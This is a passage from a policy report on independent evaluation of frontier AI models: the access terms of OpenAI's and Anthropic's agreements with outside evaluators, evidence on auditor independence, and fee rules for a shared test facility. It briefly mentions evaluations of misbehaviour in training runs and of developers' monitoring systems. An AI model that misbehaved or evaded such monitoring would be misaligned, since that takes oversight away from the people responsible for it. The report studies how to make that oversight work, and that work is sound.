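| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | That run only | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
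| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and documents, for six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
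| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |

Of the four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, Apollo's is the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is worth copying in other agreements because it lets readers see how often a company refuses.

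OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). These grounds are broad enough to cover almost anything an evaluator might want, and the promise not to hide unfavourable results is hard to enforce when only OpenAI knows what it has withheld.

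METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it will examine. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment, and the two have not yet agreed on the scope of a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.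 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the members of each team. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support most of its criticism.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, concedes more to the evaluator. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, however, Reuters had reported that both AI companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

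METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need permission to publish. A reader who sees "independently reviewed by" on an Anthropic document needs to know which tier the reviewer is in.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic chose METR, and nothing in the published terms would stop it from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time.

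Press accounts of all these agreements describe access at length but don't report fees. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. By contrast, OpenAI generally compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing but never ties payment to the results, according to Stan Ventures' summary of a company post from November 2025. Payment that doesn't depend on results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones, but evaluators may still soften their findings for fear of losing the next contract.

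Evaluation teams cost little enough that someone other than the developer could pay for them. Six people working for four months would cost $400,000 at the illustrative budget's $200,000 a year per staff member. A pool that raised $2 million a year could fund five such teams annually, and the developer would not need to know what the evaluators earned.

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

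The strongest experimental evidence on changing who pays comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants normally choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, that placed about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new audit rules.

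Under those rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent technical colleges visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and repeated their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut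 their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks, or central payment without either. A founder who copied only the central pool because it is the easiest part to set up could not count on the same results.

Gujarat's reform would mostly be harder to apply to AI testing. The law required Gujarat's plants to admit auditors, whereas AI developers mostly admit evaluators by choice. The regulator could also punish or close plants that exceeded pollution limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. An honest report on an AI model may have no legal consequences, so the reform seems more likely to improve evaluators' reporting than to make the models safer.

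Re-checks also require something definite to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings, but two evaluators who test the same model can disagree in good faith because they used different prompts or token limits. Shlegeris distinguishes evaluators who generate facts, for instance by running a capability test, from those who analyse evidence and judge whether it supports a conclusion. The Gujarat method suits fact-generating evaluators much better. When the work is judging evidence, a second team could review the same material without seeing the first team's verdict, but a disagreement would not show who was wrong.

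Any dishonesty among AI evaluators may also differ from that of Gujarat's auditors, who often reported readings that could not have been true. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests milder pressures, on a report's tone and on what it leaves out. Re-checking the report's numbers would not detect a softened tone or an omission.

### Assigning and rotating evaluators

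Random assignment works best when there are many evaluators to choose from. Suppose only four organisations can test a model for cyber risk, and one has a conflict of interest with the developer. If a fund picks one of the other three at random each year, the same evaluator has a one-in-three chance of being picked again the next year. The developer will deal with all three repeatedly and can be more helpful to those it likes. But it loses the most important part of its influence over evaluators, because it can no longer take work away from one that annoyed it.

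A draw should therefore come from a panel of evaluators qualified for the particular risk, since a cyber specialist should not run a biology trial. The developer could object on stated grounds, such as a security failing or a conflict of interest, and the fund would decide. An unlimited right to object would let the developer choose its own evaluator by rejecting names until it got the one it wanted.

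Rotating evaluators limits how close they can become to the developers they assess. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. Those periods are long for AI, but very short appointments waste effort. If an evaluator needs four weeks to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a quarter of a single 16-week assessment. Over three such assessments, it would take up only a twelfth of the time, assuming the systems did not change much. A non-renewable three-year appointment seems a reasonable compromise, because the evaluator would have time to learn the systems and would not need to please the developer to be reappointed.

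The cost of re-checks depends on the test. Repeating ten of AISI's simulated network attacks on a Claude model would cost about $850, so a facility could afford to re-check every cyber result it published. An eight-week biology trial costs $1.9 million, and repeating one in five would add $380,000 to the average cost per trial. Having a second evaluator re-analyse the original data would be much cheaper, but it could not reveal a mistake made in the laboratory.

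Any founder of the facility that is also a developer needs similar limits. A founder that pays $20 million will expect some say over the building, the budget and the opening date, but it should have no vote on who tests its models or what they publish. The founders should settle this in the founding agreement, before there are any test results to worry about.

### Why developers want to choose

Developers answer that they know best who can do the work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers can choose the timing and depth of assessors' involvement most likely to produce useful results. It is right about the shortage. If evaluators were assigned at random, an inexperienced team could be sent to test a model for biological risk and could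 honestly but wrongly report that the risk was low.

The agreements above also support the developers' case on access. No current law gives an evaluator the access Anthropic has given METR, and the Illinois audit law even lets developers restrict note-taking. Trust may explain part of the difference. A developer that had to admit an evaluator it didn't know might provide only what the law required. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

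Developers have often given the evaluators they chose very little time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Employee-level access came only in October 2026, after a summer of public incidents and the White House accord. Outside pressure probably contributed to that change at least as much as trust did.

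The need for expert evaluators also doesn't justify letting developers choose them. A fund can test evaluators' skills and security before admitting them to its panel, and developers could help write that test. This would keep out incompetent evaluators without letting a developer pick the most lenient of the competent ones. As another safeguard, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked developers in a September letter to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A developer would struggle to find several friendly evaluators, though it can find one fairly easily.

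Letting a developer choose its evaluator does less harm when the evaluator is really a contractor. The Frontier Model Forum lists adding expertise or capacity to a developer's own team as one purpose of outside assessment. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks like this, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can reasonably choose, pay and direct such contractors, provided that nobody presents their work to the public as an independent assessment.

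Some evaluators can also risk annoying a developer. Shlegeris says that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood relies instead on a large grant, which makes it dependent on a donor.

### Signs that independence is failing

Based on the Gujarat trial, a facility could first check whether many models score just below the level at which a developer's own policy would require stronger safeguards. Such a cluster may mean that someone is adjusting the tests or the reports. With only a few models a year it could easily be chance, so the facility would have to pool results across developers and several years. Re-checks give a faster warning. Honest errors should go in both directions, so if eight out of ten corrections make a model look more dangerous than the original report did, the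 original evaluators have probably been too lenient.

It is also worth tracking whether evaluators lose access after a critical report. A facility can record how many days, models and staff interviews each evaluator gets, and compare the figures before and after the report. One cut may have an innocent explanation, such as a rushed release, but such explanations would be less plausible if the same thing happened to several evaluators.

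Redactions also need to be counted, along with refusals to confirm what employees have said and the days between an evaluator's final draft and publication. When most of the evidence has been cut from a report, readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusions, and they have less reason to do so if the developer chose the evaluator.

An evaluator's accounts can also show that it relies too heavily on one client. The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when one listed client provides more than 15% of its fees. A facility could apply the same threshold to evaluators, counting free credits as well as fees. It should also ask about job offers and takeover talks. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

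How a developer treats its own staff may be the hardest sign to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety employees shortly before its November announcement, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason reportedly concerned how the three had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified, but knowing about them may make other employees more reluctant to help evaluators.

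## Calculating what later users owe early funders

When the illustrative facility opens, only its three founders have paid for the building, at $20 million each. If later users get in free, funders do better to wait than to go first. If the entry fee is too high, later users stay away and the founders get nothing back. The founders can set the fee in their first contract, before they know who will join. They don't need to set a rule for running costs in advance, because users can split each year's bill when it arrives.

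### The basic rule

A later user pays the unrecovered cost divided by the number of users, counting itself. Everyone who paid before shares that money equally. In symbols,

buy-in fee = U ÷ n

repayment to each earlier payer = U ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

where U is the unrecovered cost and n is the new number of users.

Suppose the owners write off the $60 million in equal amounts over six years. Developer D joins after year 2, when $40 million is unrecovered. D is the fourth user, so it pays a quarter of that, or $10 million. Developer E joins after year 4, when $20 million is unrecovered, and pays a fifth of that, or $4 million. The table shows payments in millions of dollars, with money received as a negative number.

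| | Each founder | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | 20.00 | | |
| After year 2 | −3.33 | 10.00 | |
| After year 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| **Final cost** | **15.67** | **9.00** | **4.00** |

Splitting each year's cost among that year's users gives the same result. The building costs $10 million for each year of its life. The three founders would each pay $3.33 million a year for the first two years. Four users would then each pay $2.5 million a year for two years, and five users would each pay $2 million a year for the last two. In total, each founder would pay $15.67 million over six years, D would pay $9 million over four years and E would pay $4 million over two years.

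The two methods agree because a buy-in fee is a purchase of future use. Just before D joins, each founder has paid for a third of the remaining $40 million. Once there are four users, each should have paid for a quarter. D buys a quarter, and each founder sells D the difference between a third and a quarter. The same calculation works for any number of later users.

The rule also works in some awkward cases. If D and E both join after year 2, each ends up paying $8 million, whichever signs first. If the founders spend another $6 million just before D arrives on security that will last the remaining four years, the unrecovered cost rises to $46 million and D's fee to $11.5 million. A user that leaves early has already paid its share through year 6, so its departure costs the others nothing as long as it gets no refund.

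### Charging nothing, or charging for the original cost

Founders could instead let later users join for free, or ask them for an equal share of the original $60 million. Under the original-cost rule, D pays $15 million, which reduces each founder's cost to $15 million. E then pays $12 million, and the other four get $3 million each, so each of the five has a net cost of $12 million.

| | No repayment | Unrecovered cost | Original cost |
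|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder's final cost | $20 million | $15.67 million | $12 million |
| D's final cost | Nothing | $9 million | $12 million |
| E's final cost | Nothing | $4 million | $12 million |
| Founder's cost per year of access | $3.33 million | $2.61 million | $2 million |
| E's cost per year of access | Nothing | $2 million | $6 million |

The original-cost rule is best for founders only if D and E still join. Suppose access is worth $3 million a year to every developer, after running costs. D would refuse to pay $15 million for four years of access worth $12 million, and E would refuse too, because its two years are worth only $6 million. Each founder would then have paid $20 million for access worth $18 million. Each would lose the same $2 million with no repayment, so the founders would not build under either rule.

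Under the unrecovered-cost rule, D and E both join and each founder gains $2.33 million. D still does slightly better than the founders, gaining $3 million, because later users avoid the early years, which cost the most per user because the fewest users share them. The rule greatly reduces the reward for waiting but doesn't always remove it.

### Depreciation and interest

The fee depends on how fast the owners write off the building. In the table, only the write-off schedule changes, and amounts are again in millions of dollars.

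| Write-off schedule | D's fee | E's fee | Final cost per founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts over six years | 10.00 | 4.00 | 15.67 |
| Equal amounts over three years | 5.00 | 0 | 18.33 |
| In line with falling usable capacity | 8.75 | 3.00 | 16.33 |
| Rooms over 20 years, the rest over six | 10.58 | 4.93 | 15.24 |

Under a three-year schedule, E joins for free even if the accelerators still work in year 5. The capacity schedule borrows an idea from *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026), which models operators that invest together in shared infrastructure and gives each period a factor between 0 and 1 for the share of installed capacity that is available. The row uses assumed factors of 100% in the first two years, 80% in the next two and 60% in the last two, so early users pay more because the equipment is better then. In the last row, $7 million of the rooms' cost is still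 unrecovered after year 6, and each of the five users has paid for a fifth of it.

Later users aren't present when the founders write the contract, so the founders will be tempted to choose a slow depreciation schedule. One safeguard is to use the schedule the founders apply to similar equipment in their own accounts. A company that writes off its own chips over five years would struggle to justify an eight-year schedule to D.

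Interest makes less difference. At the 7% a year used earlier for the cost of capital, the building costs $12.6 million a year instead of $10 million. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments cover more interest and less of the original sum at first. The unrecovered cost is therefore $42.6 million after two years and $22.8 million after four, which raises D's fee to $10.7 million and E's to about $4.6 million.

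Founders might also ask D for interest on the $40 million for the two years before it joined, which would bring the fee to about $11.4 million. Under the year-by-year logic, though, the founders should pay that interest themselves, because they were using the facility in those years and D was not. Timing still matters to them, because without interest each founder's repayments total $4.33 million but, discounted at 7%, are worth only about $3.7 million on opening day.

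### Unequal use and public grants

Equal shares are unfair if D needs half as much capacity as each founder. The fix is to give each user a weight and charge

buy-in fee = U × w ÷ W

where w is the newcomer's weight and W is the total for all users, including the newcomer. If each founder has a weight of 1 and D has a weight of ½, D pays a seventh of the $40 million, or $5.7 million. If E then joins after year 4 with a weight of 2, it pays $7.3 million, and D gets half as much of that as a founder does.

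*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) applies the same principle to road tolls, dividing each part of a joint cost among those who share it, in proportion to their weights. In its three-player example, equal weights give shares of 30, 45 and 15. Doubling the middle player's weight changes the shares to 20, 60 and 10. Users will argue about the weights because they affect the shares so much.

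Reserved capacity is probably a better weight than hours used, because users can state it in advance and it determines how large a cluster the founders have to build. A user that understated its needs to save money would be limited to the smaller amount when the cluster was busy.

Public grants raise the question of whether founders may charge later users for costs the grants covered. Suppose a government pays $20 million of the building cost and each founder pays $13.33 million. The table shows final costs, in millions of dollars, under three ways of treating the grant.

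| Treatment of the grant | Each founder | D | E | Left in a public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the fee | 10.44 | 6.00 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Charge for it, and earlier payers keep the money | 9.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Charge for it, and put the public share in a fund | 10.44 | 9.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

If earlier payers keep everything, a founder pays no more than D for two extra years of access, and much of the public money goes to the founders. Leaving the grant out spreads its benefit over all users. A fund is better if the government wants more models tested, because the $4.67 million can pay the fees of developers that cannot afford them.

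### Charging for the risk that nobody joins

The founders pay before they know whether D will join. If there is a 50% chance that it will, a $10 million fee brings in only $5 million on average. The fee would have to double to $20 million to bring in an expected $10 million. D would then pay as much for four years as each founder paid for six.

Doubling the fee also assumes that D is equally likely to join at either price. If the higher fee cut the chance of D joining from 50% to 20%, the founders would expect $4 million instead of $5 million. The higher fee raises expected revenue only if the chance stays above 25%. In the example where access is worth $3 million a year, D would pay no more than $12 million, so a $20 million fee would bring in nothing.

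The founders may need a much smaller premium. Assume again that six years of access are worth $18 million to each founder, and ignore E. With an even chance of a $10 million fee from D, each founder's expected cost is $18.33 million, so the facility is not worth building. A $12 million fee lowers the expected cost to $18 million, which is just low enough. This 20% premium gets the facility built but takes everything D stands to gain. If D and E were both certain to join, a 5% premium on D's fee would leave D no better off than a founder. If the founders would have built the facility for their own use anyway, they need no premium.

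There is also a case for making the premium rise over time. *EU broadband* (2019), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera on companies that invest jointly in broadband networks, argues that latecomers should pay more because they face less risk. Otherwise investors would gain by holding back their money at the start. But the unrecovered cost falls over time. Suppose the premium is 10% for each year since opening. D would pay $12 million to join after two years or $7 million after four, so waiting would save it $5 million, the same as with no premium. The premium has to rise faster than 10% a year to discourage delay.

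Nobody has a reliable way to set the figure. In its response to draft European guidelines, Oxera complained that they gave regulators few tools for measuring risk and did not settle whether to add a premium to the price of each line or to the joining fee. For a test facility, the joining fee seems the better place, since a premium on every accelerator-hour would also discourage users from running tests after they joined.

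### The airport problem and the Shapley value

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how airlines should divide the cost of a shared runway, which is similar to the buy-in problem. Larger planes need a longer runway, and one long enough for the largest plane serves the others at no extra cost. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the many ways of dividing the bill.

Suppose a small plane needs a runway costing $20 million, a medium plane one costing $40 million and a large plane one costing $60 million. The most natural rule divides the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that need it. All three share the first $20 million, the medium and large planes share the next $20 million, and the large plane pays the last $20 million alone. The small plane therefore pays $6.67 million, the medium plane $16.67 million and the large plane $36.67 million.

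The Shapley value gives the same figures by a different method. Each user pays the amount they would add to the cost if users arrived one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The small plane adds $20 million if it arrives first and nothing otherwise. It arrives first in a third of the orders, so it pays $6.67 million. Littlechild and Owen proved in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that a simple rule already proposed for landing charges always gives the Shapley value.

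The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only method with all four properties set out in *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017). The shares add up to the total cost, identical users pay the same, and a user that adds no cost pays nothing. When two costs are combined, each user's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* reaches a similar result for runways alone, starting from properties a fair landing charge should have.

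Thomson points out that the stretches can be periods of time, as when businesses in one building share the cost of lighting until each of them closes. The test facility's users instead start at different times and finish together. E needs the last two years, which cost $20 million, D needs the last four ($40 million), and each founder needs all six ($60 million). Dividing the cost of each stretch equally among the users who need it gives shares of $4 million for E, $9 million for D and $15.67 million for each founder, so the basic buy-in rule is a Shapley value.

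That result assumes that two years of access costs $20 million, a third of the total. If E on its own would have to build the entire $60 million site, the first user in each imagined order would pay $60 million and the rest would pay nothing. Each of the five users would come first in a fifth of the orders and so pay $12 million on average, which is the original-cost rule. Both rules are therefore Shapley values, calculated under different assumptions about what a late user would have had to spend by itself.

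The appropriate rule differs between parts of the facility. A developer can rent accelerators for two years, so their cost divides roughly by time, but it would probably have to build an entire secure room even for short use. Shapley shares of separate costs can be added together, so founders could apply the original-cost rule to the $10 million of rooms, power and cooling and the unrecovered-cost rule to the other $50 million. D would then pay $10.8 million and E $5.3 million.

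Thomson also requires that no group pay more than it would on its own, since it could otherwise leave and build for itself. Suppose E wants a fifth of the cluster for two years and uses it 60% of the time, or about 2.1 million accelerator-hours. At the January 2026 price of $5 an hour, renting that time would cost $10.5 million. If users split the facility's running costs equally, E's share would be $3.2 million, bringing its total payment to $7.2 million under the unrecovered-cost rule and $15.2 million under the original-cost rule. Only the unrecovered-cost rule would meet Thomson's requirement. At the October price of $8.50 an hour, renting would cost $17.9 million and both rules would meet it.

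The runway comparison does not hold when the facility is busy, because one developer's pre-release test can keep another developer's test off the cluster, whereas a small plane does not shorten the runway for a large one.

### When a newcomer causes delays

A founder can get $3.33 million back from D and still regret letting D in if D's tests delay the founder's releases. Gopalakrishnan, Mukherjee and Tulabandhula (2016), in *The Costs and Benefits of Sharing*, study the same problem in shared taxi rides, where each extra passenger lowers the fares but adds a detour. They require that each passenger's fare plus the inconvenience of detours never rise in total when someone new gets in.

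They then define sequential fairness. When a newcomer joins, part of the overall gain goes to the newcomer and the rest to earlier passengers, in proportion to the extra inconvenience each suffers. If everyone is going to the same place, the newcomer pays

β × P + (1 − β) × (K + H)

where P is the price of travelling alone, K is the added cost of the ride, H is the total harm to earlier passengers and β is the share of the gain that goes to them. Even when β is zero, the newcomer has to compensate everyone it delays.

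Suppose D's arrival costs founder A $5 million in delays, because the two release models at the same time of year, and costs B and C $1 million each. D would otherwise spend $16 million elsewhere, and it adds nothing to the building cost. The overall gain is $16 million minus $7 million of delays, or $9 million. If the founders receive a third of that gain on top of compensation for the delays, D's fee is $10 million. This is the same total as under the basic rule, but it is divided differently among the founders.

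| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from delays | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Net result if the founders share the fee equally | −$1.67 million | $2.33 million | $2.33 million |
| Payment under sequential fairness | $7.14 million | $1.43 million | $1.43 million |
| Net result under sequential fairness | $2.14 million | $0.43 million | $0.43 million |

With equal repayments, A would vote to keep D out. With sequentially fair ones, all three founders want D in.

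The method is hard to use in full because A has an incentive to exaggerate its losses. A taxi's detour can be measured, but only A knows how much it loses when a release is delayed by a week. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also admit that their condition may be too strict where the cost of the service is fixed, as in a priority queue, since keeping everyone from becoming worse off could mean adding capacity with each arrival. They suggest allowing limited harm. A facility could pay earlier users a set sum for each day a newcomer delays their tests, and use equal repayments for the rest.

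### Rewarding early arrival

Developers may all wait if each expects its share of the cost to fall when others go first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, prove that if the total cost never falls when a user joins, there is a cost-sharing rule with three properties: a user's share never rises as others join, a user never pays less by arriving later, and each user pays its Shapley value on average if all orders of arrival are equally likely.

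Their method rearranges the real order of arrival into an imaginary one and charges each user the cost it adds in the imaginary order. For a single fixed cost, the method puts each new arrival at the front of the imaginary order, so the newcomer pays the whole cost. At the illustrative facility, E would pay $60 million and everyone else would get their money back. All three properties hold because no user wants to arrive last and each is equally likely to do so.

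In practice, E would stay away. The model lets users choose when to arrive but doesn't account for whether access is worth the bill to them. The order of arrival also isn't random, because small and young developers are likely to come late. A rule that is fair on average over all orders could therefore be consistently unfair to them.

A gentler rule has the same three properties when the cost is a single fixed sum. Under the original-cost rule, every share falls from $20 million to $15 million and then to $12 million, and a developer ends up with the same share no matter when it joins. The unrecovered-cost rule fails the strict test on waiting, because a founder that waited two years would pay $9 million instead of $15.67 million. The founder would also lose two years of access, which the theory leaves out. At $3 million a year, that access is worth $6 million, slightly less than the $6.67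 million the founder would save. If access were worth $4 million a year, the founder would lose more by waiting than it saved.

Research on sharing value rather than cost has met the same problem. One early rule gives all the value to the first participant who turns out to be essential. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives an example in which A can create value with either B or C. A's Shapley value is two-thirds of the total, but if B arrives first and A second, the rule gives B everything. The paper's alternative gives every essential participant a share, and those who arrive earlier get at least as much as those who arrive later.

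Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025), in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, go further and require that a newcomer who adds value receive something immediately. They find rules that do this and still give nobody a reason to delay, but under these rules shares need not match the Shapley value on average. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because a fee schedule that is perfectly fair over 120 hypothetical orders of arrival does a facility little good if it drives away the only developer ready to join.

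### The case against repayment

The founders have already spent the $60 million by the time D arrives, so letting D use an idle accelerator adds a cost of about 21 cents an hour in electricity. Suppose a small developer, F, would use the site after year 4. Access is worth $2.5 million to F and another $5 million to the public, because testing makes an accident less likely. If the fee is $4 million, F will not pay it, so the $7.5 million of benefit is lost and the founders collect nothing from F.

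The argument is stronger for published test software, since F can copy it without taking anything from anyone. A fee for past development would only keep some models from being tested. It is also somewhat unattractive for large developers to collect money from smaller competitors, particularly if those competitors need the tests to satisfy a law.

No shared AI test site appears to have charged later users a fee, so we can only guess how many developers one would deter. The closest analysis, *Co-Investment in Mobile Edge Computing with Infrastructure Update and Dynamic Participation* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025), concerns small data centres that telecoms operators and online service providers build together. Companies can join or leave at set dates. Entry fees and exit penalties must together at least make up for whatever the remaining members lose from the change. Companies join only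 if their gain covers the fee.

If nobody leaves, those conditions set a minimum and a maximum entry fee. It makes sense to turn away an entrant that cannot cover the harm it causes, because its arrival would do the group more harm than good. But excluding F is wasteful if F would use idle machines and harm nobody. The $4 million fee is far above the minimum, which is close to zero, and above F's maximum of $2.5 million. In simulations by Sakr and colleagues, letting companies come and go while also adjusting capacity raised both the total gain and the network operator's share of it. Because the operator provides the infrastructure, this result gives some support for admitting later users on terms that also reward whoever built the site. However, Sakr and colleagues assumed a trusted third party that knows everyone's gains, which no facility would have.

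The main reply to the objection is that without repayment, the infrastructure may never be built. In the example where access is worth $3 million a year, each founder gains $2.33 million after receiving $4.33 million in repayments. If D and E both joined free, each founder would instead lose $2 million, and a founder that foresaw this would not build. This reply does not apply if grants or a levy paid for construction, or if the founders would have built anyway.

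It has little force for software in any case. The illustrative budget already treats test development as a running cost, so the buy-in fee includes none of it. A small charge for a private test suite may still make sense, because each new user might leak it. If each new user adds a 2% chance of losing a test that would cost $2.9 million to replace, a charge of $58,000 would cover the expected loss.

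A fee waiver is the best option for small developers. It costs the founders almost nothing if the developer would not have paid, but every developer will claim that it would not have. A revenue test is harder to manipulate. The facility could waive the fee for developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and phase it in evenly up to $2 billion. If E had revenue of $1 billion, it would pay a third of the normal $4 million. Even a full waiver for E would cost each founder $1 million and leave each with a gain of $1.33 million. Waiving D's fee as well would wipe out that gain, so founders need to decide who qualifies before they build.

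The contract must also specify whether a developer with a waiver counts as a user when the next developer joins. Suppose F gets in free just before E arrives. If F counts, E is the sixth user and pays $3.33 million. If F doesn't count, E pays $4 million, and the founders and D lose nothing by admitting F. The simplest rule is to count F only if a public fund pays its fee. The fund in the grant example could cover one full fee of $4 million at that point, with $670,000 left over, but only after receiving E's payment.

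A waiver could require F to pay for its own electricity and use only hours that nobody else wants. At 60% use, the facility has about 3.5 million idle accelerator-hours a year, and the electricity for 100,000 of them would cost F about $21,000. Waiting for idle hours would not suit a developer with a release deadline, so it would have good reason to pay the full fee.

Some developers can afford the fee but not all at once. E could pay $2 million a year for two years instead of $4 million on joining. If E left after one year, the founders and D would be $2 million short, so they might ask for a deposit or a slightly higher yearly price. Even then, paying yearly could suit a young company that may not exist in two years better than a discount would.

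## Repayment rules already used in other fields

No shared AI test site appears to have charged a later user a buy-in fee, but pesticide makers, chemical importers, electricity customers and governments have each been repaying others in their own group for decades. Their formulas are mostly cruder than those in the previous section. Most of their disputes have been about which costs should be repaid and what happens until the two sides agree.

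| Regime | Who repays whom | How much | Time limit | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide law | Later sellers repay the company that paid for safety tests | No formula | 15 years after the data reached the regulator | Private arbitrators |
| EU chemicals law | Later registrants repay earlier ones | An agreed share, or equal shares if they cannot agree | 12 years | The European Chemicals Agency |
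| British electricity rules | A second customer repays the first | A reasonable share, based partly on capacity | 10 years | The energy regulator |
| CERN and the European Southern Observatory | New member states compensate existing ones | Set by the members' council | None | The council, before the state joins |

### Pesticides and the missing formula

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States. *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2005) reports that registering a new pesticide takes more than 100 tests and studies. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets a second company rely on the first company's tests instead of repeating them.

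The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets the terms for using another company's data. For ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, a second company needs the first company's permission to use its data. After that, the second company only has to offer compensation, and 15 years after the first company submitted the data, they are free to use. Because the ten years start at registration and the 15 years start at submission, compensation is available for only three years if the EPA takes two years to register the ingredient. The first company can also earn up to three more years of exclusive use by registering minor uses, which in this case would leave no compensation period.

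The EPA does not delay the second company's registration while the two companies argue about money. If they have not agreed within 90 days of the offer, either can ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision is final except in cases of fraud or other misconduct. The second company loses its registration if it refuses to take part or to pay, and the data owner loses its right to compensation if it refuses to take part.

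The law does not give the arbitrator a formula for setting compensation. The 1972 version required "reasonable compensation" and left the EPA to settle disputes over the amount, but an EPA official told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it." In 1978 Congress removed the word "reasonable", along with a reference to the cost of producing the data, and had arbitrators settle the disputes instead. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), a case about how arbitrators then decided compensation.

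PPG had used Stauffer's data to register butylate, a weedkiller. The arbitrators put the cost of the relevant tests at $2.93 million and ordered PPG to pay half. They added a royalty of 15 cents for each pound PPG sold from 1983 to 1992, because Stauffer's data had let PPG start selling about five years sooner. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (1986), an article in a Columbia University law journal, estimates that the royalty would total about $14 million before inflation, almost ten times PPG's share of the testing cost. The court let the award stand because the law set no standard that the arbitrators could have violated. At the same ratio, developer D's $10 million fee at the illustrative facility would come with about $96 million in royalties, far more than the facility cost to build.

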